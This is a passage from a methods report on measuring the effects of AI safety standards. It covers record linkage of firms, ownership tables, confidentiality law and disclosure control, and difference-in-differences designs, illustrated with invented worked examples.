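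Many projects set two thresholds, accept the pairs above the upper one, reject those below the lower one and have people review the rest. Reviewers can consult company registers, websites and subsidiary lists in annual reports. Kim and Jo, in *Patent Assignee-Firm Bridge with Web Search Results*, included web searches in the matching procedure and linked 88.2 per cent of US patents to firms. As with job adverts, reviewers should also check random samples of the accepted and rejected pairs to estimate how many errors remain.

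### Keeping a history of ownership

A correct link can become wrong when a company changes owners. Researchers therefore need a table with one row for each period of ownership, giving the company, its owner, the start and end dates, and the source. They can then link each record to the company's owner on the record's date.

xAI, for example, published a new version of its safety framework in December 2025. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and signed the White House accord that September. A table with only the current owners would credit SpaceX with a safety framework at a time when it did not own the developer. A table that stopped in 2025 would show xAI as a developer outside the accord.

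Acquisitions can also distort the apparent timing of adoption. Suppose a large developer buys a start-up in 2027 that has held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate since 2025. If the linked records omit the acquisition date, the developer would appear to have adopted the standard in 2025, two years before it owned the start-up.

### Whether probabilistic matching scales

Lane writes that probabilistic matching has become less useful because it needs common identifiers in each file, takes a lot of time and does not scale well. She sees more promise in machine learning and large language models.

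Scale is no longer a good reason to reject probabilistic matching, although her point about it was fair for older software. The British Ministry of Justice's *Splink Master Record* explains that the ministry tested existing open-source packages and found none that could handle tens or hundreds of millions of records. The ministry then built its own free tool, Splink, which uses the Fellegi–Sunter model. According to Splink's *Fast, accurate and scalable data linkage and deduplication*, the tool can link a million records on a laptop in about a minute and more than 100 million on larger systems. It also estimates the agreement rates from the data, so users don't need a set of correctly matched examples. Real World Data Science's *Deduplicating and linking large datasets using Splink* (2023) mentions companies among the things people have matched with it.

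Lane's point about common identifiers is partly right. Splink does not need a unique number for each firm, but it works best with several fields that are not closely related, such as a company's name, turnover, sector and telephone number. City and postcode are a poor combination because one largely predicts the other, so using both would count nearly the same evidence twice. Splink is also not designed for files that contain only company names, so it is unsuitable for many lists of job adverts and incidents unless researchers first add addresses or websites from elsewhere.

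Matching 80 frontier developers against 20,000 incident entries produces only 1.6 million pairs, so the number of comparisons hardly matters. It is harder to determine which company was responsible for a product on a particular date. A language model with web access could propose answers for a person to check.

### What linkage errors do to the result

Suppose a study covers 10,000 firms, of which 200 have a certificate. The linkage flags 200 firms as certified, but only 160 of them are, and it misses the other 40 certified firms.

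| | Really certified | Not certified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the linkage | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,760 | 9,800 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Certified firms test 60 per cent of their models before release and other firms test 50 per cent, so the true difference is 10 percentage points. Only 80 per cent of the flagged firms are certified, which makes the flagged group's average 0.80 × 60 + 0.20 × 50 = 58 per cent. The unflagged group's average is barely above 50 per cent. The study therefore finds a difference of about 8 points.

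In general, the measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by a factor. That factor is the share of flagged firms that are certified plus the share of unflagged firms that are uncertified, minus one. Here it is 0.80 + 0.996 − 1, or about 0.80. A researcher who has estimated both shares by checking a sample can divide the measured difference by this factor to recover the true difference.

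The 40 false links cause nearly all of the error. If the linkage had found the same 160 certified firms without flagging any others, the measured difference would have been 9.96 points, because 40 missed firms have little effect on a comparison group of almost 10,000. Missing certificates caused more error in the earlier CertSearch example because the missed adopters made up a fifth of the comparison group. When adopters are rare and the comparison group is large, a high threshold for accepting links is usually better, even though it leaves a smaller sample.

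The formula assumes that linkage errors are unrelated to the outcome. This is true only if certified firms that the linkage missed test as many of their models, on average, as those it found, and uncertified firms wrongly flagged as certified test as many as other uncertified firms. The assumption is often wrong, because small firms are harder to link and probably also work differently.

If small firms test less than large ones and are harder to link, a certificate with no effect can appear to increase testing. In a hypothetical example, large firms test 70 per cent of their models and small firms test 40 per cent, whether or not they are certified. Half of the 200 certified firms are large, as are half of the 9,800 others, so both groups have the same average testing rate. The linkage makes no false links, but it finds 95 of the 100 large certified firms and only 45 of the 100 small ones.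 The average among the 140 firms identified as certified is then (95 × 70 + 45 × 40) ÷ 140, or 60.4 per cent, against 54.9 per cent among the rest. The missed links alone produce this difference of more than 5 percentage points.

Comparing large firms with large firms and small firms with small firms would remove this error. If the certificate's effect differs by firm size, the researcher also has to weight the two results by the shares of large and small firms among all certified firms, not by their shares among the linked firms.

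The patent data contain a similar imbalance. Fort and colleagues matched about 75 per cent of all patent records across US and foreign owners, but found no match for about 65 per cent of the owners. The unmatched owners must therefore have held relatively few patents on average. Not all of the missing matches are errors, because the Census list excludes foreign companies without US employees.

Linkage can also get worse over time. The match rate for US patent owners fell from about 95 per cent in the early 1980s to 90 per cent in the late 2010s. Even if the true number of patents had stayed constant, the number of matched patents would have fallen by about 5 per cent. Researchers comparing the years before and after a standard should check that the match rate stayed the same in both groups of firms.

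### The Census Bureau's business files

Linking each of the six sources once to a central list of firms takes less work than linking all 15 pairs of sources separately, and it avoids contradictory links. For US companies, the most complete candidate is the Census Bureau's Business Register, but researchers need permission to use its confidential records.

*Redesigning the Longitudinal Business Database* (Chow, Fort and colleagues, 2021) describes how the register works. Its basic unit is the establishment, a single place of business. Each establishment has an address, an industry code, its payroll and number of employees, and a firm identifier shared with any others under the same ownership. The bureau updates the register from surveys and tax filings. A second file, the Longitudinal Business Database, joins the yearly versions of the register from 1976 onwards so researchers can follow a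 business over time. It covers private employers outside farming.

Linking a firm's records across years is difficult when its identifier changes. If a business starts paying its payroll taxes under a new tax number, the register may show one business closing and another opening. The bureau repairs many of these breaks by matching names and addresses. New Zealand's statistics office had a similar problem with firms that changed their legal status, and *Keeping it Together* found that repairing the broken identifiers materially reduced the apparent rate at which businesses opened and closed. In a study of AI standards, an unrepaired break could make an established developer look like a new firm with no history before the standard.

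Ownership information in the register can also be out of date. The bureau asks relatively large firms every year which establishments they own, but it updates this information for many others only with the economic census, every five years. A small AI company that changed hands in 2023 could stay listed under its old owner for several years, so researchers would still need their own ownership table.

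Fort and colleagues linked patents to these files in stages, from the strongest evidence to the weakest. They first looked for businesses that matched the patent owner's full name and two parts of its address, such as city and state. They then tried the full name with one part of the address, the full name alone, and finally part of the name. Once an owner matched, they left it out of later stages. Where several businesses matched, they chose between them by how similar the names were and which business matched the owner most often. They also excluded businesses with no payroll around the time of the patent.

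They also used matches from other years to fill gaps. If the same patent owner matched a firm in 2010 and 2014 but had no match in 2012, they assigned the 2012 patents to that firm too. About 7 per cent of the final matches came from this step. The method would also suit certificates, since a firm that renews a certificate appears in the registry several times, perhaps with small differences in its name.

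The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Dynamics Statistics of Patenting Firms (BDS-PF)* draws on this linkage and gives its overall quality:

| Patent owners | Share matched to a firm | Share of matches that are right (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| US | 92% | 94% |
| Foreign | 58% | 81% |

The match rate alone does not measure accuracy, because accepting every doubtful pair would raise it. To estimate precision, Fort and colleagues compared their links with an especially reliable set from an earlier method. That method, which Dreisigmeyer, Goldschlag and colleagues (2018) developed further in *Building a Better Bridge*, also checks patent owners against their inventors' job records. Fort and colleagues warn that the reliable set is not typical of all patents, so precision may be lower for others. Even precision of 81 per cent would be a serious weakness in a study that includes foreign AI developers,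 since nearly one link in five would point to the wrong firm.

Researchers have linked other sources to the same files. *Matching Compustat Data to the Longitudinal Business Database, 1976-2020* describes a method for matching companies listed on the stock market, using tax numbers, names, addresses, telephone numbers and industry codes. Chen (2026) made an initial attempt to link the Bureau of Labor Statistics' data on producer prices to the Census list, and had to rely on firm names, states and industries. An agency with its own list of participating firms may not have to do this work itself. Dominy, Glick and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Multiple U.S. Census Bureau Data Assets to Create Standardized Profiles*, describe a free Census service that links agencies' records, including those of business assistance programmes, to the bureau's data. Its tables describe participants before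 they joined, which could help show how firms that adopt a standard already differed from other firms.

The Census files leave out companies with no employees in the United States, which excludes many foreign developers. They also arrive late. In 2021, Chow and colleagues put the usual delay at two years. The published statistics on patenting firms end in 2022, before NIST released its AI framework. The files are better suited to studying thousands of ordinary American firms than to answering questions about frontier developers quickly.

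### Establishment, firm, corporate group or model

Before joining anything, researchers have to decide what one row of the final dataset represents.

| Unit | When it fits | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Establishment | A certificate covers particular offices, or a rule applies in one state | Most AI records do not identify an office |
| Firm | One company signs a contract, employs staff or holds a certificate | Subsidiaries may share staff and policies |
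| Corporate group | A parent sets safety rules for all its companies, or a law counts their combined revenue | Large groups contain much unrelated business |
| Model | A standard requires a test before each release | No official identifier exists, and names and versions change |

Different sources use "firm" to mean different things. In the Census files, a firm includes all the US establishments under common ownership, so it is closer to the American part of a corporate group than to a single legal company. A certificate names a legal entity.

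Applying information about a larger unit to a smaller one can create false adopters. The U.S. Census Bureau gives the example of a firm with establishments in manufacturing and finance that receives a patent for its manufacturing work. The firm then also counts as a patenting firm in finance. A dataset that counted all of Amazon as certified because four of its cloud services are certified would make the same mistake.

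It is safer to store each record at the smallest unit it clearly describes and combine records only when the question requires it. A study of pre-release testing would have one table with a row for each model, giving its version, release date and developer, and a separate table of firms and their owners. If another company builds a chatbot on the model, the data should name both companies, because an incident may result from gaps in the developer's testing, the other company's changes or both.

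Counting models also makes a small sample look larger than it is. Forty models from eight developers are not 40 independent cases, because models from the same developer usually share testers, policies and managers. If a developer replaces its head of safety, the change may affect all of its later models.

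## Confidentiality when few firms are involved

Linking records can reveal confidential information that no single source contains. Suppose a state payroll file with the names removed shows one new employee at a small AI developer in early 2026. If only one person's online profile mentions joining that developer in those months, anyone with both sources knows what that person earns.

A linked study could also expose trade secrets, such as how much a firm spends on testing or what it plans to release. Some records contain security details, such as how a developer guards its model weights, or a prompt that still gets a model to help make a weapon. Removing the firm's name does not make such a prompt safe to publish. Researchers seldom need these details, because it is usually enough to record when a test took place and whether the developer acted on the result.

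### US confidentiality laws

A project that linked certificates and contracts to payroll and tax records would come under several laws at once.

| Law | What it protects | What it permits | Main limit for a study of AI standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title 13 of the US Code | Data that people and businesses give the Census Bureau | Statistical work by people who have sworn to keep the data confidential | The research must benefit the bureau's own programmes |
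| Title 26 of the US Code | Tax returns, including those behind the bureau's business files | Sharing with the bureau for censuses and related statistics | The tax authority, the IRS, must also review the project |
| Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA) | Data that federal agencies collect for statistics under a pledge of confidentiality | Statistical uses only | It does not cover reports that firms file with a regulator |
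| State laws on wage records, under a federal rule | Unemployment insurance records that identify a worker or an employer | Disclosure to public officials and their contractors, or with written consent | Each state's law must allow it |

A person who wrongly discloses data can face up to five years in prison under Title 13 or Title 26, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025).

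The Census Bureau's *FSRDC Research Proposal Guidelines* (2026) tell researchers to leave out any analysis that has, or could seem to have, a regulatory purpose. The bureau also expects proposals to avoid specific policy recommendations. A researcher could therefore propose to estimate how employment changed at firms that adopted ISO/IEC 42001, but probably not to check which developers were breaking SB 53.

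Projects that use tax data must offer the bureau at least two benefits. One example in the guidelines is comparing the bureau's business register with outside records of mergers and reporting ownership changes the register missed. A study of AI developers needs an ownership table anyway, so it could offer the same benefit with little extra work.

The bureau also forbids links that completely match one of its datasets to an outside one, because they would reveal which firms were in the data. With tax data, a complete match would also reveal that a particular firm had filed a return. A list of six frontier developers might match completely, whereas a list of 2,000 certificate holders will always include some firms that don't match.

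A federal agency could in principle use CIPSEA to run a new survey asking developers about their testing. The government summary *Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (2002)* explains that the law covers any federal agency that collects data for purely statistical purposes under a pledge of confidentiality, and that deliberate disclosure is a felony.

The same law lets the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) and the Bureau of Labor Statistics share business data. In Orrell's collection, Nancy Potok, a former US chief statistician, explains that the expected improvements never came because Congress did not make matching changes to tax law. Much of the Census Bureau's business data comes from tax returns, so the permission to share was of little use without those changes.

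The federal rule on wage records protects employers as well as workers. According to the Employment and Training Administration's *What are the exceptions to the confidentiality requirement?* (2023), it also covers information that someone could foreseeably combine with public sources to identify a worker or employer. A firm or worker can sign a release, but only to provide the signer with a service or benefit, or to run or evaluate a public programme. A state evaluating its own AI law would therefore have a stronger case for using a release than a researcher studying a private standard.

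Some states have made sharing easier. Lane's *The Role of WLMI and Research Entities* describes a group of Midwestern states that share education and workforce data on a secure cloud platform, with a committee of state representatives approving each project. It also describes a project using Ohio's wage records to study businesses that hire people trained in AI research, so state law does not always rule out this kind of work.

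### How researchers get access

Most outside researchers use confidential Census data at a Federal Statistical Research Data Center, a secure site usually hosted by a university or a similar institution. The process has six main steps:

1. The researcher discusses a two- or three-page outline with the centre's administrator.
2. The researcher submits a full proposal through a federal portal, listing the datasets, the planned links, the equations and the results to be published.
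3. The Census Bureau reviews the proposal, as does the IRS if it involves tax data.
4. The researcher gives fingerprints, passes a background check and swears to protect the data.
5. The researcher analyses the data on a system without internet access. Some data are also available remotely, according to the Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process*.
6. Reviewers check every result before it leaves the system.

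The last step limits what a study of AI developers can publish. The bureau mainly releases the results of statistical models, with averages and similar figures only to support them. It requires extra review if a project releases more than 5,000 estimates from a sample, or more than one for every 30 firms or people. A study of 3,000 firms could release 100 estimates without exceeding the second limit, but a study of eight developers would exceed it with a single estimate.

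Any result published from the bureau's linked data on employers and workers must also come from a sample covering at least three states. A study of testers at Californian developers alone therefore could not use these data.

The official estimate for approval is 12 to 24 weeks, and the Congressional Research Service warns that it can take longer if a state must also agree. The whole proposal process often takes six months to more than a year, according to USC's *Proposal Process*. The University of Utah's *Future RDC Researcher FAQ* adds three to four months for the background check, which researchers cannot begin until the bureau approves the project.

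A researcher who started in December 2026 might therefore first see the data between September 2027 and the spring of 2028. Projects then typically last three to five years. This timeline is tolerable for a study of how thousands of companies responded to ISO/IEC 42001, but far too slow for advising a legislature on next year's models.

### Access in Europe

American research centres admit only people who have lived in the United States for at least three of the past five years, which excludes most European teams. The UK and the EU have their own systems.

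The UK's Digital Economy Act 2017 lets accredited researchers use de-identified government data for approved projects that serve the public good. The project does not have to benefit the statistics office, so a study of AI standards is easier to justify than under Title 13. Many researchers can connect to the Office for National Statistics' secure system from their own institution, and the office's staff check results before release.

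Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, first recognises the research organisation and then considers each project. It also consults the national offices that supplied the data, so a study could lose a country's data if that country's office objects. Neither system would give researchers access to developers' test logs.

### The planned National Secure Data Service

In 2017 a commission set up by Congress called for a National Secure Data Service to make government data easier to use for research. In 2022 Congress authorised a five-year demonstration of the service, run by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the National Science Foundation (NSF). NCSES's *Legislation and Alignment* still describes the project as a demonstration, and the full service does not yet exist.

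NCSES's *Demonstration Projects* reports that the demonstration has included nearly 40 projects, about 60 per cent of which are complete. They range from guides for data users to trials of linking records without exchanging names. NSF's *The National Secure Data Service* (2026) lists a virtual enclave, a secure remote system where approved users would work with restricted data. More states joined the demonstration in early 2026.

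The service could save researchers from negotiating separately with each agency. But the 2022 law limits the planned system to statistical purposes, and the restrictions in tax law and state wage rules would still apply on a shared computer system. Data on AI developers would also have to compete with many other uses for the $9 million a year authorised for the whole demonstration.

### Why removing names is not enough

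A table of frontier developers by headquarters and number of employees would identify most of them even with names removed. Publishing only totals is safer, but each firm can subtract its own figure from a total to find the combined figure for the others.

Suppose five developers report their yearly spending on safety:

| Firm | Spending ($ million) |
|---|---|
| A | 400 |
| B | 250 |
| C | 30 |
| D | 15 |
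| E | 5 |
| **Total** | **700** |

Suppose five firms spend 700 in total, of which firm A spends 400 and firm B spends 250. If a statistics agency publishes the total, B can subtract its own 250 and learn that the other four spent 450. B then knows that A spent at most 450, which is only 12.5 per cent above the true figure.

Many statistical offices use the p% rule, which treats a total as risky to publish if one contributor can use it to estimate another's figure to within p per cent. *Designing formally private mechanisms for the p% rule* (2020) notes that this often happens when one or two firms dominate an industry.

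To apply the rule, the agency adds up the figures for every firm except the two largest and compares the sum with p per cent of the largest firm's figure. The three small firms spent 30 + 15 + 5 = 50. If p is 15, the threshold is 0.15 × 400 = 60, and the agency must withhold the total because 50 is below it. If p were 10, the threshold would be 40 and the agency could publish the total.

The rule tests what the second-largest firm could work out because that firm can estimate the largest firm's figure most closely. C, for example, would subtract its own 30 from the total and get 670 for A, which is 67.5 per cent too high. But the rule assumes that B knows nothing about the small firms except that they spent something. If B guesses from their job adverts that they spent about 50 between them, it can work out A's figure almost exactly.

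Withholding one number may not be enough. If the agency also publishes that all 30 AI companies spent 900 in total and that the 25 outside this group spent 200, anyone can subtract to find the withheld 700. The agency then has to withhold another figure, which statisticians call secondary suppression.

### Other ways to protect the figures

| Remedy | How it protects firms | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
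| Wider groups | Adds more firms to each total | Includes firms that the standard does not affect |
| Ranges | Replaces exact figures with bands | Hides changes within a band |
| Added noise | Changes figures by random amounts | Can hide the standard's effect |
| Delayed release | Makes figures less useful to competitors | Results arrive after decisions |
| Encrypted identifiers | Lets organisations match records without exchanging names | Does not protect the published results |
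| Results computed inside the firm | Keeps raw records with the firm | Someone must check the firm's data |

Adding two firms that spent 5 each would bring the total to 710 and just satisfy the rule at 15 per cent. About 92 per cent of the spending would still come from A and B, so the figure would mostly describe those two. Combining many more firms hides the largest ones better but makes the standard's effect look smaller. If a standard raises testing by 20 percentage points at five developers, and the agency averages them with 45 firms the standard doesn't cover, the average rises by only 2 points.

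Publishing ranges can also hide changes. If an agency reported spending as "$500 million to $1 billion", a 20 per cent rise from $700 million to $840 million would leave the published range unchanged.

Adding noise works well for large groups but badly for five firms. To blur A's spending by about 15 per cent, the agency would need to add a random amount with a standard deviation of about 60. A researcher comparing the years before and after a standard would have two such errors, so the standard deviation of the difference would be √2 × 60, or about 85. If the standard led every firm to spend 10 per cent more, the total would rise by only 70, which the researcher could not distinguish from the noise.

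If 500 equal firms had spent the same 700, each would have spent 1.4. Noise of about 0.2 would then make any one firm's figure uncertain by about 15 per cent, while a rise of 70 in the total would still be obvious.

An agency can instead multiply each firm's figures by a secret factor that stays the same every year. This roughly preserves the trend, but when two firms make up most of the total, either one can use the trend to estimate how fast the other is growing.

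The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on 4 June, bans two of the main US statistical agencies, the Census Bureau and BEA, from using noise in their official statistics. Under the order, less detailed figures are the preferred alternative, and withholding is a last resort. BEA says it had been about to adopt noise for company data and has turned to rounding and wider groups instead.

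Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026) report in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?*, based on a panel with Census leaders, that papers from the research data centres are exempt. They also report that agreements with 12 states require noise in the Census Bureau's linked data on workers and employers. Those agreements remain in force, but the bureau may renegotiate them, so a researcher planning to use these data should ask which rule will apply when the results are ready.

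UK guidance is more flexible. The Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026) allows different solutions for different datasets, based on a detailed risk assessment.

Delaying publication is most useful when firms supply data under their own agreements. A developer may not mind if competitors learn in 2029 what it spent on testing in 2026, but by then it may have replaced the models and tests that the data describe. A delay of a few years does not remove the confidentiality protection for data covered by Title 13.

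### Linking and calculating without sharing records

Privacy-preserving record linkage lets two organisations find the firms they have in common without showing each other their lists. In a simple version, both use the same secret key to turn each firm's registration number into a code. A third party without the key then compares the codes and joins the records that match. The list of AI developers is short, so without a key, anyone who knew the method could calculate every developer's code and see which ones appeared in the data.

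Codes made from names would often fail to match, since "Google LLC" and "Google Inc" produce different codes. Other methods encode fragments of each name so that similar names have similar codes, but the similarities also help an attacker work out the names. People also can't review doubtful pairs as easily when they see only codes. For a few dozen developers, a trusted person with both lists would probably make fewer matching mistakes.

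Secure multiparty computation goes further by letting firms calculate a joint total without revealing their own figures to anyone. America's DataHub Consortium's *Site Map* lists a case study of this method among the projects connected with the planned data service. The technique would not solve the problem with the five developers, because the total would still be 700 and B could still subtract 250.

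Computing results inside the firm is more promising for test logs. A researcher writes a program that calculates, for example, how many days before release each model's last dangerous-capability test ended. The firm runs it on its own logs and returns only the results, so the prompts and security details never leave the firm.

The developer could still leave out an embarrassing model or change the dates. An outside auditor should therefore choose the records, watch the program run and compare a sample of the logs with other evidence. A result about one developer also identifies that developer, no matter how safely the firm calculated it, so the researcher needs the firm's permission to publish it.

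### Whether to name firms

Customers and legislators may need to know which developer tests poorly. An average for five developers will not help a hospital choose between two of them, and it lets a careless firm benefit from the others' good record. Naming firms also gives those with poor results a reason to improve. Public rankings such as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* already name companies.

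A developer that expects to be named in a report may refuse to answer surveys or define incidents as narrowly as the law allows. Naming firms could hurt careful ones most, since they tend to find more faults. SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential, which may encourage fuller reporting. Confidentiality seems to have had that effect among Danish air traffic controllers, although protection from punishment may have mattered more there.

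Researchers can reasonably decide whether to name a firm based on where their information came from. They can name firms when they use published safety documents or disclosures that a law makes public, since no one supplied these in confidence. For confidential answers, they should name a firm only if it agrees and no law forbids it.

When one firm agrees to have its figure published, it can expose another firm that has not agreed. If A lets the agency publish its 400 alongside the total of 700, C can subtract A's 400 and its own 30 from the total to estimate B's figure at 270, only 8 per cent above the true figure.

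### Statistical use and enforcement

US law defines statistical use as describing or analysing groups without identifying the people or organisations in them. But to enforce a rule, a regulator has to prove what a particular firm did. Title 13 separates the two uses by barring confidential census reports as evidence in court or administrative proceedings without the respondent's consent.

This separation can delay the discovery of false safety claims. Suppose a developer says publicly that 20 people test its models, and a researcher in a secure room finds from confidential records that it employs only two testers. The researcher cannot report the firm to California's attorney general, so the state would have to discover the discrepancy through its own investigation. People might use poorly tested models in the meantime.

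Allowing the researcher to report the firm would probably help only once. Other developers would learn that answers given for research could lead to a fine, and their lawyers would start reviewing every reply. Researchers would then learn less from future surveys about the failures they most need to study. The National Academies also treat confidentiality and purely statistical use as the way to keep the trust of data providers.

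If the law permits, a regulator can safely give a statistics agency its incident reports to link to confidential business data. The agency can then return estimates for large groups of firms, but not the linked records. Firms also need to know which body is asking. The EU's AI Office, for example, enforces the rules for general-purpose models, so developers might answer a voluntary survey about their testing failures more openly if a statistics office ran it instead.

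## Separating a standard's effect from other causes

Accurately linked records might show that certified firms hired more safety staff after a standard appeared, but not that the standard was the reason. To show that, researchers need to know what the same firms would have done without the standard, which is called the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so researchers usually estimate it from a comparison group of firms that the standard did not affect.

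### A worked difference in differences

Lane suggests difference in differences for AI standards. The method takes the change among affected firms and subtracts the change among comparison firms over the same period. In this invented example, the outcome is the share of AI job postings that are for safety roles:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified firms | 4% | 9% | 5 points |
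| Similar uncertified firms | 3% | 6% | 3 points |
| Gap between them | 1 point | 3 points | **2 points** |

Someone who looked only at the certified firms would credit the standard with all 5 points. Comparing the two groups only afterwards would give 3 points, but the certified firms already had a 1-point lead. Difference in differences removes both the shared rise and the earlier lead, which leaves an estimate of 2 points for the average effect on the firms that became certified. Firms that stayed uncertified might respond differently if a law forced them to follow the standard.

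The estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the standard, the average share at certified firms would have risen by as much as it did at uncertified firms. In the example, the share at certified firms would have risen from 4 to 7 per cent. The two groups may start at different levels, but everything else that affects hiring must change their shares by the same number of points. If safety hiring would instead have doubled in both groups, certified firms would have reached 8 per cent without the standard, and the standard added only 1 point. Researchers should therefore decide before seeing the results whether they expect equal changes in points or in proportion.

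The usual test is to check whether the gap was stable before the standard. Parallel trends are easier to believe if it stayed close to 1 point in each of the four preceding years. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) warn in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* that such tests often have too little data to detect a worrying difference in trends. Continuing the analysis only when the test finds no difference can also distort the results.

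A more informative approach is to assume that, after the standard, other causes moved the gap between the groups by no more than it had ever moved before. If the gap widened by 2 points in the year after the standard, and had never moved by more than half a point in a year before it, the standard's effect is between 1.5 and 2.5 points, before allowing for chance. If the gap had once moved by 2 points in a year, the range is 0 to 4, and the standard may have had no effect.

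### Threats to the comparison

Selection can bias estimates of a standard's effect because firms choose whether to seek a certificate, and the choice may reflect their plans. A firm that plans to sell software to hospitals might both get certified and hire testers because of that plan. Difference in differences removes fixed differences between firms, but not differences in how they would have changed without the certificate. The best response is to compare certified firms with firms of similar size, business and past hiring, ideally including some that sought the certificate a few years later.

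Better matching can change the estimate considerably. *Constructing a More Closely Matched Control Group in a Difference-in-Differences Analysis* (2020) estimated how an increase in mountaintop removal mining affected death rates. With every available comparison area, the estimate was 94 extra deaths per 100,000 people. With closely matched areas, it was 28, and the confidence interval, from −8 to 64, included zero. Matching cannot account for plans that don't appear in the records, so researchers should also check an outcome that the standard shouldn't affect, such as adverts for sales staff. If those also grew unusually fast at certified firms, the firms were probably just expanding.

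Firms that helped write the standard may already comply with it, which lowers the average effect of certification. Researchers can use committee membership lists and old safety documents to identify firms that complied before the first draft, and report their results separately.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry best practice, although their reporting was not always consistent or sufficient. Researchers studying the law's effect will therefore learn more from what the frameworks contain than from whether they exist.

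Firms can start preparing for a standard before its official date, when they see a draft. If the figure for certified firms had already risen from 4 to 5 per cent by the official date, while the comparison group's had not moved, a study that used that date as its baseline would measure a rise of 4 points instead of 5. Its estimate of the standard's effect would fall from 2 points to 1. A baseline from before the first public draft avoids this, and plotting the results by month helps to show when the groups began to diverge.

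A certified firm may also have to comply with the EU's AI Act, a customer's contract and a state law. Researchers should compare certified and uncertified firms that face the same laws. They can also look for a practice that only one of the rules requires. If every certified firm is subject to a new law and no uncertified firm is, the data cannot separate the law's effect from the standard's, and researchers should report the combined effect.

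A standard can also affect the uncertified firms used for comparison. A certified firm may ask its suppliers to run the same tests, or its testers may leave for an uncertified firm and take their methods with them. If such contacts caused 1 point of the uncertified firms' 3-point rise, the standard's true effect on certified firms is 3 points rather than the estimated 2. If certified firms instead hire testers away from uncertified ones, which then cut their testing, the estimate will be too high.

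Contract records and online profiles can help identify which uncertified firms have close ties to certified ones and which have few. If safety hiring rose faster at the closely tied firms, some of the standard's effect probably spread to them. The Californian green building study used neighbouring cities in much the same way.

Leading firms may already do most of what a standard requires by the time it appears, leaving them little to change. In a hypothetical case, certified firms increase the share of models they test from 95 to 97 per cent, while comparison firms catch up from 60 to 80 per cent. The difference-in-differences estimate is then 2 − 20 = −18 percentage points, as though certification had sharply reduced testing. Researchers can avoid this by comparing firms that started at similar levels and by choosing outcomes with room to improve, such as how long testers spend on each model.

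### Firms that adopt at different times

Firms obtain certificates in different years, which economists call staggered adoption. For years, researchers analysed such data with two-way fixed effects, a regression that accounts for each firm's usual level and for yearly changes common to all firms, then estimates a single effect of certification. The estimate is reliable if certification has the same effect on every firm in every year, but it can be badly wrong if the effect grows over time.

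The next table shows two equal-sized groups of firms over time. Without certification, the share of safety postings would have stayed at 4 per cent in both groups.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified from 2025 | 4% | 6% | 10% |
| Certified from 2026 | 4% | 4% | 6% |

Certification raises the share by 2 points in a group's first year and by 6 points in its second. The regression nevertheless gives an effect of zero, because it averages two comparisons of the groups' gains. Between 2024 and 2025 the early group gained 2 points and the late group none, which gives +2. Between 2025 and 2026 the late group gained 2 points and the early group 4, which gives −2. If the early group had reached 12 per cent in 2026, the regression would have given −1, even though certification raised the share in both groups.

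Econometricians call the second calculation a "forbidden comparison", because it uses already certified firms to estimate what would have happened without certification. Two newer methods avoid it. One, by Callaway and Sant'Anna, compares each year's newly certified firms only with firms not yet certified, and averages the results using weights the researcher chooses. The other, called imputation, fits the regression only to firms and years without certification, uses it to predict what certified firms would have done without certification, and subtracts the prediction from what they did.

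Both methods would give the correct 2-point effect for 2025, but neither could estimate an effect for 2026, when no uncertified firms remain. A study should therefore include firms that never seek a certificate. Both methods also depend on parallel trends.

The old regression fails less often in practice than the example might suggest. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to help re-estimate 1,430 results from 116 economics papers. The estimate changed sign in 14.9 per cent of comparisons with the averaging method and 12.0 per cent of those with imputation. Some of these changes were noise, and Hull put the chance of a statistically significant result with the wrong sign at 2.4 and 0.7 per cent respectively.

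Studies of businesses seem more vulnerable. Proserpio (2026), in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, applied the same approach to 355 results from 40 papers and found that the estimated effect changed sign in 25.1 and 18.0 per cent of comparisons. The old and new methods disagreed mostly in data where firms or other units entered and left, or where every unit eventually adopted. Data on AI companies will include many start-ups, closures and takeovers, so a study of ISO/IEC 42001 should use one of the newer methods.

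### Synthetic controls, randomised offers and buying rules

When a standard affects a single firm, researchers can build a synthetic control, a weighted average of other firms that closely matches the affected firm's record before the standard. Suppose the affected developer tested 50 per cent of its models in 2024 and 60 per cent in 2025. Developer X tested 40 and then 50 per cent, and developer Y tested 70 and then 80 per cent. Weighting X by two-thirds and Y by one-third gives an average that matches the affected developer in both years. If X tests 55 per cent and Y 85 per cent in 2026, after the standard takes effect, the average is 65 per cent. If the affected developer tests 75 per cent that year, it is 10 points above the estimate of what it would have tested without the standard.

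Two years of data are too few in practice, because a weighted average of other developers could easily match the affected developer by luck. If the affected developer already tests more of its models than any other developer does, no weighted average of the others can match it.

*From Coverage to Consequences* (2025) addresses a related problem in its study of Tennessee's 2005 cuts to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Before the cuts, the trend in death rates had been much flatter in the comparison states than in Tennessee. The study recommends a hybrid method, synthetic difference in differences, when there is no strong evidence of parallel trends. Its confidence interval for the effect on deaths still ran from 32 fewer to 12 more per 100,000 people.

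A randomised offer deals with selection more convincingly. Nobody can force randomly chosen companies to adopt a standard, but a government could use a lottery to offer free help with certification to half of the firms that apply for it. If 40 per cent of the firms with an offer become certified, against 15 per cent of the others, the offer raised certification by 25 percentage points. If safety hiring also rises by 0.5 points more among firms with an offer, the effect of certification is 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 2 points.

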